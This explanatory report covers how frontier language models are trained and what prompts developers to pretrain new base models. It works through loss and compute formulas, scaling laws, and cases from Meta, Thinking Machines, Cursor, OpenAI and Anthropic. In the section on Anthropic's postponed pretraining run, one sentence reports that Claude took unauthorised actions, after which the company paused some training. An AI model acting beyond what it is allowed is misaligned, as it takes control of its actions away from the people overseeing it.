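# What drives each new generation of frontier AI models: data, compute, algorithms and architecture

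## Base models, updates and version numbers

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Software picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Repeating this produces answers, computer programs and commands to other software. Frontier models, the most capable models of their day, include Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini series. New versions appear every few months. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* (2026), OpenAI made four releases between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out less than a year apart.

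Developers sometimes train a new network from scratch on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining, to produce a new base model. At other times they train an existing base model further, which makes the release an update. Either way, the new model usually does better than the old one, and outsiders find it hard to tell why. Four ingredients could be responsible. Data is the text, code, images and tasks from which the network learns. Compute is the amount of arithmetic that training takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Algorithms are the procedures for training. Architecture is the layout of the network: how many layers it has, how wide they are and what each one calculates.

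### From raw text to a finished product

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, divides AI development into six stages: data collection, pretraining, post-training, system integration, deployment, and monitoring and updates after release. The stages overlap in practice.

Teams first gather text from the internet and other sources, filter out harmful material, delete duplicates and balance topics and languages. A program called a tokenizer then splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, and gives each one a number. During pretraining, the network processes this text and predicts each next token. After each batch of predictions, the training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens slightly more likely. Pretraining takes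 weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

The resulting base model has broad knowledge but is a poor assistant because it has not yet been trained to follow instructions. Developers train it to do so in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and the algorithm adjusts it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. RL on mathematics and programming also produced the reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

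Frontier developers publish few of these details. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published nearly all of them for its smaller models in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The largest of the six is a mixture of experts, an architecture in which only a few of many sub-networks process each token, so the model uses about 23 billion of its 375 billion parameters per token. The team pretrained it on 15.1 trillion tokens, in passages of about 8,000 tokens. It then continued with the same next-token objective on 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data, a stage it calls mid-training. For post-training, the team used RL to train five versions of the model, each in a different area: search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while abstaining where the model could not answer. It merged the five by combining their parameters,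 which took a few minutes, and closed the remaining gaps with supervised fine-tuning. Post-training took 13.3 days in total.

The K2 example also shows where each ingredient comes in. The team had to settle the architecture before training began. They used data at every stage, moving from web pages and generated text to long documents and records of software agents at work. The algorithmic choices included the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. The team held it constant through most of the pretraining runs, whereas developers often lower it towards the end.

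Pretraining long took most of the compute used to train a model. When legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, its share was 90 to 99%, according to the research group Epoch AI, which adds that this has become less true since. Varun Singh, who leads pretraining at Arcee AI, cited a more even split in the talk *The Base Model is Dead* (2026). The head of Xiaomi's MiMo laboratory said that pretraining and post-training took roughly equal shares of compute for the final model.

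Users interact with a system that includes software around the model. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and filters. Some of the apparent progress between two releases can therefore come from the surrounding software.

### Pretraining loss

Developers track pretraining with a single number. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the aim of pretraining as a sum: take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, take its logarithm, and add these up over the text. Training should make the sum as large as possible. Averaging it, reversing the sign and measuring it on text that the model has not seen gives the pretraining loss:

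L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(correct token)

Here N is the number of tokens and ln is the natural logarithm. A token adds nothing if the model gave it a probability of 1, because ln 1 = 0, and adds a lot if the model gave it a low probability. Lower values are better.

Suppose a model is given the text "The capital of France" and the next three tokens are "is", "Paris" and a full stop. If the model assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, their negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. These add up to 2.30, so the loss is 2.30 / 3 ≈ 0.77. A better model that assigned "Paris" a probability of 0.5, with the other two unchanged, would have a loss of 0.54. Researchers also call this loss cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. It is about 2.2 for the weaker model, which means its average uncertainty was the same as if it were choosing among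 2.2 equally likely tokens.

No model can bring the pretraining loss to zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, noted in November 2026 that the lowest achievable loss is unknown. The loss also measures only part of what makes a model good. Kaplan (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pointed out that it does not depend on the RL stage. A reasoning model therefore has the same pretraining loss as its base model, however much better it is at mathematics.

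### Training compute and scaling laws

For a dense model, one in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, a short formula gives the approximate training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six counts the operations per parameter per token. The network takes about one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction, and about four more operations in the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. The European Commission (2025) recommends the formula to companies that must estimate their compute under the AI Act, which presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities". The Commission recommends it only when the parameters far outnumber one twelfth of the tokens in the input, because otherwise additional computation that grows with input length becomes noticeable.

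The largest of K2-Horizon's three small models has 6.9 billion parameters in its layers and was pretrained on about 22 trillion tokens. Its estimated pretraining compute is therefore 6 × 6.9 billion × 22 trillion, or about 9 × 10^23 FLOP. Including the two large tables that translate between tokens and the network's internal numbers raises the parameter count to 9.0 billion and the estimate to 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. This choice changes the estimate by 30% even for a fully documented model. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%. For a mixture of experts, the usual shortcut is to count only the active parameters, which gives about 2 × 10^24 FLOP for K2-Horizon's largest model. Counting all its parameters would give a figure sixteen times as high.

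Someone who knows the hardware but not the model can estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they were used, the peak speed of each chip and the fraction of that speed actually used. The Commission gives the example of a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100. At half the chip's peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, that comes to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to training runs of different sizes, that predicts how loss falls as parameters, tokens and compute grow. A common form is L = L₀ + a × C^(−b), where L is the loss, C is compute, L₀ is the floor, and researchers estimate the constants a and b from the runs. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the loss above the floor. If b were 0.05, for example, the fraction would be about 11%. Developers rely on scaling laws because testing choices at full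 size is too expensive. The K2 Team set its learning rates by a rule it had fitted across model sizes, and chose its data mix by using smaller runs to predict benchmark scores at full scale. A scaling law holds for only one training recipe, and better data, algorithms or architecture shift the whole curve.

### What further training can change

Developers can add skills to an existing model through post-training. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, made Grok 4.6 by starting from the parameters of Grok 4.5 and adding post-training, partly on anonymised records of work in the code editor Cursor, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). Style is even easier to change, because supervised fine-tuning teaches tone and format most directly. To add newer knowledge, developers can resume next-token training on recent text, which is called continued pretraining, or connect the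 model to a database of recent facts without changing its parameters.

Developers can also extend a model's context length, the amount of text it can take in at once, after pretraining. K2-Horizon's largest model went from about 8,000 tokens in pretraining to 512,000 by the end of mid-training. The K2 Team trained it on progressively longer passages and adjusted the setting the network uses to encode a token's position.

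Usage of the terms varies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses "mid-training" and "continued pretraining" for the same stage, typically 100 to 500 billion tokens long. It says the stage is meant to prepare the model for RL, using examples of reasoning with self-checks and backtracking, rather than to teach it new facts. Both purposes involve the same operation on the same network, so a developer who reports continued pretraining may have updated the model's knowledge, prepared it for RL, or both.

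Other changes normally require a new training run. The network's design fixes the shape of the tables that hold its parameters. Doubling the width of the layers makes these tables about four times as large, and the earlier training provides no values for most of the entries. Changing the tokenizer causes a similar problem. K2-Horizon's vocabulary has 250,624 entries, and the network holds a learned row of numbers for each. With a different tokenizer, row 5,000 would stand for a different piece of text, and what the network had learned about it would be wrong. Most of the layer design, such as the number of experts or the way the network relates tokens to one another, is fixed for the same reason.

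The line between a new base model and an update is not absolute. Engineers can add entries to a vocabulary, insert layers that at first do nothing, or remove parts of a network and train the rest. Through distillation, they can also train a new network on an old one's outputs, so a model with new parameters still draws heavily on its predecessor. Pretraining and post-training are also becoming harder to separate. Singh described how Nvidia put question-and-answer examples, once used for post-training, into the pretraining data of Nemotron 3 Ultra, and argued that it is clearer to ask only whether a model is learning from supplied text or from feedback on its own attempts. Pachocki agreed that the phases can blur, but said that creating a model's abilities can still be separated from the later work of drawing them out.

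The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* treat a large pretraining run, the foundational run that builds general capabilities, as the start of a new model. Anything the same provider does to the model afterwards counts as part of the same model. The guidelines are not legally binding, but they offer a practical test based on where the parameters came from, regardless of the size of the change. An update can use as much compute as the original pretraining and still count as the same model, while a new base model can be smaller than the one it replaces.

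### Version numbers and outside clues

Developers choose version numbers to suit their product line, and no convention ties the number to the base model. The Next Web and AI News (2026) both reported that GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's first retrained base model since GPT-4.5, which would mean that GPT-5 used an older base despite its whole number. By contrast, Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) describes Gemini 3.5 Flash as an iteration on Gemini 3 Flash. Anthropic also gave different names to two models with the same capabilities. Claude Mythos 5 differs from Claude Fable 5 in lacking its safety classifiers, which block certain requests, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

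The GPT-5.5 case also shows how uncertain such reports can be. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz read OpenAI's November 2026 chart of pretraining losses as showing improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards, two releases before the supposed first retraining. Either continued pretraining of an older base or a mistake in the press reports would explain the discrepancy.

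People outside the companies therefore rely on indirect evidence, most often the knowledge cut-off, the date after which the training data contain little or nothing. A later date means that the model has seen newer text, but not necessarily that it has a new base, because continued pretraining also moves the date. Two separate bases can also share a date if the developer trained both on the same collection of text. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, but this does not establish whether they have a common base. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* specifications give that model's cut-off as June 2026 and its release date as 1 September. Two to three months is ample time for continued pretraining on the newest text but would be tight for a whole new run followed by post-training and testing. However, Anthropic might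 have added the newest text only near the end of a run that had started earlier, so the dates do not show whether Fable 5.1 has a new base.

A change of tokenizer is better evidence of a new base model, because a new tokenizer normally requires a new training run. Anyone who pays for access can check for a change by sending the same text to two models and comparing the token counts. OpenAI's switch to a larger tokenizer for GPT-4o, for example, suggests that its base differs from GPT-4's. An unchanged tokenizer proves very little. Five of the six K2-Horizon models have vocabularies of the same size, but the K2 Team pretrained each of them separately. Microsoft's MAI-2 uses OpenAI's tokenizer, according to a statement by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, that Mowshowitz quotes.

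Price and speed give some evidence of a model's size, because a network with more active parameters costs more to run and, on the same hardware, answers more slowly. GPT-5.5 came out at twice the price of its predecessor, which is consistent with a new and larger base. But price also depends on commercial decisions and the chips in use. Anthropic sold Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at less than half the price of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, and buyers could not tell from this whether the network was smaller, the hardware was better or the margin was lower. Individual charges can also change separately. Between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the charge for rereading stored input fell from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens, while the charge for storing it stayed at $12.50. Speed misled observers of GPT-5.5, which produced tokens as fast as GPT-5.4 despite its reported new base. OpenAI had designed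 it together with Nvidia's newest server systems, and faster hardware can offset the slowdown from a larger model.

Developers' statements are the most direct evidence of whether a model builds on an earlier one. Model cards, the short documents that accompany a release, now often have a field for "model dependencies", as do the training-data summaries that the AI Act requires. In that field, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes the model as "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". SpaceXAI listed Grok 4.5 as the dependency of Grok 4.6 and filed the information as a second version of the Grok 4.5 summary, which is consistent with the Commission's view of a model's lifecycle.

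Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers its open-weight Gemma 4 family, describes each later member as "based on" Gemma 4. The family includes a model with 12 billion parameters and a mixture of experts with 26 billion, and further training alone cannot turn one set of parameters into the other. "Based on" must therefore also cover looser relations, perhaps distillation or a shared recipe. The same phrase in the model card for Gemini 3.5 Flash makes it likely, but not certain, that the model is an update.

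## Reasons developers give for training a new base model

Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that training a frontier model can take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). A developer that trains a new base model must also repeat the fine-tuning and RL, because the earlier adjustments were made to the old model's parameters.

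Companies have explained the expense of training a new base model in launch posts, model cards, filings and interviews, and outsiders have added other explanations. Most of these come down to five reasons: newer hardware can serve a larger network at an acceptable price, a better design can't use the old model's parameters, the company wants data or kinds of input that the old model lacked, further post-training no longer improves the old model enough, or the company wants to stop relying on another firm's model. Usually several of these reasons apply at once.

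### Hardware that can serve a larger model

A company can pretrain a network that it cannot afford to run, because pretraining happens once but the cost of answering users recurs with every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, the number of active parameters determines how much arithmetic each token takes, while the total number determines how much memory the chips need, since any expert might be required for the next token.

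New hardware can make larger networks practical, and because a larger network normally needs its own pretraining run, this gives developers a reason to start one. Inkling, a model that the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, has 975 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 1.95 terabytes, so the parameters alone would fill 25 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* also describes a compressed version at roughly half a byte per parameter, which would fit on about seven. The chips have to exchange data for every token, so models of this size benefit from server systems that link more memory at high speed.

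Anthropic faced this cost in early 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. In a leaked draft announcement reported by MediaPost, the company described the model as larger than its Opus models, expensive to run and not yet ready for general release. Anthropic's spokesperson instead attributed the slow release to caution about the model's capabilities. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical Tech Trenches blog post, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as later writing that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of its lead as a result. Cost and caution may both have played a part, but Anthropic publicly cited only caution.

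Vladimir Nesov, an outside analyst, ties the size of each company's models to the chips it can get. He expects Google and Anthropic to be able to serve the next size of flagship model in 2026 and 2027 on Google's Ironwood chips. He thinks OpenAI will need an Nvidia system that won't be installed in large numbers until 2029 to serve models of that size to all its users. A more efficient design might let OpenAI do so sooner. OpenAI's account of designing GPT-5.5 together with Nvidia's newest servers is the closest a developer has come to giving hardware as a reason itself.

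### Meta's rebuild from Llama 4 to Muse Spark

Meta released the Llama 4 family on 5 April 2025, and independent testers found it much weaker than Meta's benchmark scores had suggested. The company then released no language model for a year, not even Llama 4 Behemoth, which it had previewed at the launch.

*Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break* (Williams, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg began to reorganise Meta's AI work in June 2025. The company invested $14.3 billion in the data-labelling firm Scale AI and hired its head, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. By August the unit had recruited more than 50 researchers and started on a model code-named Avocado. In October Meta laid off 600 people from its older AI units. The new team finished pretraining by the end of December and aimed for a March release, but Meta postponed it because the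 model did worse than its rivals on internal tests of reasoning, coding and writing. Muse Spark came out on 8 April 2026, more than three months after pretraining ended, so the new base model was far from a finished product when pretraining was done.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes the model as the first product of a "ground-up overhaul" of the company's AI efforts. Meta said its team had improved the architecture, the optimisation (the method for adjusting parameters during training) and the selection of data over nine months (Fortune, 2026). It claimed that the new recipe matched the capabilities of Llama 4 Maverick, the mid-sized model in its previous family, with less than a tenth of the compute.

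Of these changes, only the change in architecture would have forced Meta to train a new model from scratch. A developer can apply a better optimiser or cleaner data to an existing model through continued pretraining, although the model partly retains what it learned from the worse data. Outsiders cannot judge how much the architecture changed because Meta did not disclose Muse Spark's parameter count, architecture, training data or training methods, according to *Life After Llama*.

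New kinds of input do little to explain why Meta trained Muse Spark as a new base model. Muse Spark accepts text, images and speech, and is "natively multimodal", meaning that Meta trained it on more than text from the outset. But Meta had already advertised Llama 4 as the best in its class for multimodality.

The change of staff may matter as much as any technical reason. Meta brought in a new team under a new head because the previous model had failed, and that team had little incentive to build on it. The people who made the choice published the launch post after they knew the result, so Meta's description of Muse Spark as "small and fast by design", quoted by IT-Online, calls for some caution. Meta presents the model as the first step on a "scaling ladder", on which each generation tests the recipe before the company trains a larger one. That plan is sensible, since a mistake wastes less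 compute in a small run, but a company that had wanted a larger model and run short of time or chips could have described the result in the same words.

Meta's plan for successively larger models also implies more new base models. Meta says that each generation "builds on" the last, which for a larger model presumably means reusing the training recipe. Muse Spark 1.1 followed three months after the first version, according to Fortune (2026). The short interval and the version number suggest an update to the existing base, but 1.1 could have a new base, because Meta was already developing its next generation when it launched the first.

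### Inkling, Composer 2 and the choice between one's own base and another firm's

Thinking Machines had no earlier base model of its own to update, so it could either pretrain one or adapt another developer's. It had experience with adapting through Tinker, its service that lets customers fine-tune other firms' open-weight models. In December 2025 it added Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to the service (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Seven months later the company released Inkling, which it says it trained from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video.

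The formula from the previous section gives a rough estimate of Inkling's pretraining compute. The model uses 41 billion parameters per token and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about 6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion, or 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than five times the estimate for K2-Horizon's largest model and slightly above the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A company that starts from another firm's open-weight model avoids this pretraining.

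One reason to train a new base model is to handle a wider range of inputs, as Inkling's design shows. According to Hugging Face, Inkling was the first open model with about a trillion parameters and a context length of a million tokens to take in text, images and audio natively. A native model converts pieces of images and sounds into the same kind of internal numbers as words and learns from all of them together. A company can instead attach a separately trained image or audio component to a finished text model, which is cheaper, but the text model will have learned language without any images or sounds to connect it to. Thinking Machines, Inkling's developer, could have added audio to an existing open model, but it could not have found one of that size and context length that already handled all three types of input.

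The other reason is control. Thinking Machines said that it was releasing Inkling's full weights "so that people can make it their own". Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives the licence as Apache 2.0, which allows businesses to modify the model and sell the result. A company whose main service is customisation has an interest in owning the model its customers customise, because it can then choose the sizes, the licence and the date of the next version. Thinking Machines is already preparing a smaller model, Inkling-Small, with a similar recipe. This sequence of products suggests that the company wants independence, but its stated reason concerns its customers' freedom more than its own.

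Thinking Machines Lab disclosed very little about its training data. The company states in its *Training Data Documentation* that it began collecting data for model development in 2025, removes duplicates and low-quality material, and uses synthetic (software-generated) data. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found "almost nothing of interest" in the documentation and remarked that the model card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American developers. Outsiders can download Inkling's parameters and examine its architecture, which they cannot do with Muse Spark, but they have to rely on the company's account of Inkling's training data.

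Cursor, which makes the code editor of the same name, reportedly built its coding model Composer 2 by applying further RL to Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 instead of training a new base model. This suits Cursor's business. RL readily improves programming ability because a computer can run a program and check whether it works. Cursor also has records of how programmers use its editor, and few other firms have similar records. Its customers have less need for broad knowledge of history or medicine, which requires a great deal of pretraining.

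Building on Moonshot's model makes Cursor dependent on Moonshot. Composer 2 would inherit the model's tokenizer, layer design and most of its knowledge, and Cursor could not change these without a new pretraining run. If Moonshot stopped publishing weights, Cursor would need another supplier or a base model of its own. Using another company's base model also makes it harder to trace what went into a release, because the company selling the model did not choose the pretraining data and may not know what they were.

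### Limits to post-training

The claim that post-training has run out of gains is the hardest of the five reasons to document, but it has a plausible mechanism. RL strengthens successful attempts, so the model must sometimes succeed before RL can help. In a hundred attempts, a base model that solves a type of problem one time in ten will produce about ten successes to learn from, while one that solves it one time in ten thousand will almost certainly produce none. A better base model would solve some of these problems often enough for RL to improve on them. This agrees with the distinction that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI drew between creating a model's abilities and drawing them out.

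OpenAI's reported switch to a new base for GPT-5.5 fits the pattern. In March 2026, chief executive Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the company had finished pretraining a model code-named Spud and expected a "very strong model" within a few weeks. This timing supports the press reports, though OpenAI's loss figures raise doubt about them. But the availability of Nvidia's newer servers would explain a restart at that point equally well. For the GPT-6 series, the case for a new base rests on indirect evidence, such as pretraining losses.

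Developers' other statements suggest that they still expect a lot from post-training. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused RL on its latest models for two weeks to strengthen its research environments and monitoring. It had also put its largest planned RL run on hold while it gathered evidence that the model would behave as intended. Planning a run of that size suggests that OpenAI does not think RL is exhausted. Meta said that RL on Muse Spark gave "smooth, predictable gains". Williams thinks Meta's problem lies in post-training, where he considers Anthropic and OpenAI much better, and that Muse Spark's strong benchmark scores probably overstate its usefulness.

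Google has given the clearest answer on whether a particular model had a new base. It confirmed in the model card that Gemini 3 Pro was not a modification of an earlier model, but did not explain why it trained a new base.

A direct answer of this kind is more trustworthy than an explanation of motives. Google's engineers know whether they started the training run from an older model's parameters, so a false answer would be a lie that a former employee could expose. It is easier to give a flattering account of motives afterwards, because a large company usually has several and can choose which to mention.

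### Anthropic's postponed run

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier base model from November to January 2027. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that AI companies should slow down enough to develop the technology safely, and offers Anthropic's own measures as first steps. The delay will last at least six weeks and is meant to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment" (Amodei, quoted in Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Alignment means how closely the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

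Both aims are easier to pursue before a run than after it. A pretraining run produces parameters that a thief could copy and use without paying for the training, so protection has to be in place before the parameters exist. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. To improve alignment, it is revising its pretraining data and RL environments, and it checks major new algorithms for safety before using them in training. The next base model may therefore differ from the one Anthropic would have trained in November.

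Amodei considers the six-week delay substantial because only a few months often separate the industry's leading American companies. Smaller-scale research continues, and he expects it to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from its RL, pretraining and inference teams, to security and alignment work, and it is now moving more than 100 others.

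Customers would hardly have noticed a delay to Anthropic's next base model, because the company released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Haiku 5.5 in October, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Its sales depend on such releases. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest reported quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, which drew on the prospectus. That figure counts updates as new models, so Anthropic can keep selling new versions while the next base model is delayed.

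Anthropic told investors before the public that it had recently delayed pretraining a new frontier base model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. The disclosure came in its *S-1*, the prospectus it filed on 26 October, where the company listed the delay among the risks to its business and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Press accounts of that passage mention theft, and Amodei's essay adds alignment as a reason.

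Tech Trenches treats the two as one delay, presented first as a risk and then, once the shares were trading, as a sign of responsibility. The lengths are compatible, since six weeks is more than a month, but the wording in October could also describe an earlier postponement. Anthropic had already paused work in some training environments and assigned pretraining researchers to security after Claude took unauthorised actions, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on 1 September. Amodei's statement that no incident prompted the latest delay may be accurate, but the company was already moving staff to security after earlier incidents.

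Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the dates. Outsiders never saw the original schedule and will not see the run begin, and Anthropic alone decides when the security work is good enough. The post still concludes that Anthropic did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That is a fair reading, since slower progress was unwelcome news for a company about to sell shares, which makes the admission more credible than the same claim in a launch post. But companies list risks generously in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the mention there is weak evidence of how much the delay mattered. The evidence that there was a delay is stronger than the evidence for its exact length or motive.

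Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day of the essay, but this does not help settle the question because, as Tech Trenches points out, index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons.

Independent observers inside the company could confirm such dates. Amodei wants the law to require evaluators with employee-like access, and Anthropic has begun working with some voluntarily. The evaluation group METR was inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. The company filed its prospectus during METR's visit, but the findings from the visit that Tech Trenches reports concern the speed of AI progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, who welcomed the commitment to embedded evaluators, writes that the companies have not yet given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

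## Estimates of the compute used for each generation

Developers seldom publish how much compute they used for each model, so outsiders estimate it from what they can learn about chips, training time, model size, prices and test scores. Evaluators with full access to the companies could one day report the figure.

### Methods and margins of error

Epoch AI maintains a widely used database of training compute, and its *Estimation* explains how it estimates compute that developers have not published. If a developer has published a model's parameter count (P) and the number of training tokens (D), Epoch estimates the number of operations as 6 × P × D. Otherwise it works from the hardware, which requires a figure for utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so utilisation in large runs is typically 30 to 50%. Epoch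 prefers to count operations because it often has to guess the utilisation. When it studied what had driven the growth of training compute, it had utilisation figures for only 22 models.

Outsiders have to estimate GPT-4's training compute from the hardware used and the length of the run. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained it on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. An A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. At one-third utilisation over 95 days, the run would have used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

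If even the hardware is unknown, Epoch can work backwards from benchmark scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that would produce the new model's scores. This works only if the new model was trained about as efficiently as the others. If it was trained more efficiently, the estimate will be too high. Other analysts use the price of a model's tokens to infer its size, and then its training compute.

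Epoch grades its estimates by uncertainty, with a 90% chance that the true value lies within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate, 10 of a "likely" one and 31 of a "speculative" one. The GPT-4 estimate is speculative because the information about its training time and hardware comes from second-hand reports. If the central estimate is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the interval runs from about 7 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is wide enough to include K2-Horizon's largest model, at about 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

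### Chips for a run of 10^27 FLOP

Until GPT-5, each whole-numbered GPT generation used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern, according to Transformer. The hardware formula, turned round, gives the number of chips for such a run:

chips = FLOP ÷ (effective FLOP per second × seconds)

If each chip performs 7 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, finishing a 10^27 FLOP run in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) requires 10^27 ÷ (7 × 10^14 × 7.8 million), or about 184,000 chips.

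That speed, 7 × 10^14 FLOP per second, is optimistic for an H100. It is about 70% of the chip's peak in 16-bit arithmetic, and at the usual 30 to 50% the same run would take between 260,000 and 430,000 chips. The H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise, and the same speed is only 35% of that peak. Epoch counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations alike, so two runs with the same FLOP figure can take quite different amounts of chip time.

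Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips and probably more. For a hundredfold increase over GPT-4, he estimated 800,000 H100s running for months. He multiplied GPT-4's 25,000 A100s by 100 and divided by about three, because an H100 is about three times as fast. The second estimate is higher mostly because it assumes a run of about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times GPT-4's compute, and chip utilization no better than GPT-4's.

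Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the equivalent of 384,000 H100s (90% interval 276,000 to 485,000) based on the electrical capacity that OpenAI disclosed, or 506,000 (297,000 to 773,000) based on its reported cloud bills.

You estimated that the run would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which he said "would be pretty irresponsible". OpenAI needed the chips to serve its users, which took about 44% of its compute by one estimate, and to run experiments. Most of its 2024 compute went to experiments, according to press reports summarised in Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Developers test a training recipe in small runs before committing months of chip time to it, so giving up experiments to make room for a large run would have made that run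 riskier.

### GPT-4.5 and the smaller GPT-5

OpenAI had already attempted a big step up with GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. According to *AI in 2025*, the editorial of an annual review of AI safety research, the model took about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, explained that no single cluster could supply enough chips, so the company spread the training over several (quoted in Lockwood, *GPT 4.5*). OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times GPT-4o's prices. Lockwood thinks the prices probably reflect the model's size.

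Many observers found GPT-4.5 disappointing. You believes that OpenAI judged it worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic, and saw this as "a big disaster". OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer service within a few months, presumably because it cost too much to run. Users still liked it, and nine months after its release it ranked among the top five on LMArena, a site where people compare the answers of anonymous models. It also invented facts much less often than other models.

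GPT-4.5 did about as well as expected for its size. The blogger tmychow tested this in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* using the eight text-only Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months of 2024 and had little time to improve its recipe between them, so differences in their scores should come mostly from compute. Extrapolating from these models, with an assumed tenfold increase in pretraining compute from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, tmychow predicted scores no better than those GPT-4.5 achieved. The tenfold figure is an outside estimate, and Meta's recipe may scale differently from OpenAI's. But GPT-4.5's pretraining loss also suggests that the run succeeded, since Mowshowitz notes that it is close to that of GPT-5.5, released in 2026.

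GPT-5 followed in August 2025. It probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Developers had typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training, so OpenAI could triple post-training with little extra compute. With the RL methods that appeared around September 2024, tripling post-training compute improved a model at least as much as tripling pretraining compute did. In Epoch's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could reach the same performance with $20 million and $2 million. Epoch calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate from limited data.

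OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but in RL the model has to produce a great many attempts, and each attempt takes more compute with a larger model. OpenAI also needed time to test the methods and collect tasks for them, while Anthropic's models were beating its own at programming. Epoch thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments as well as the final training run, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

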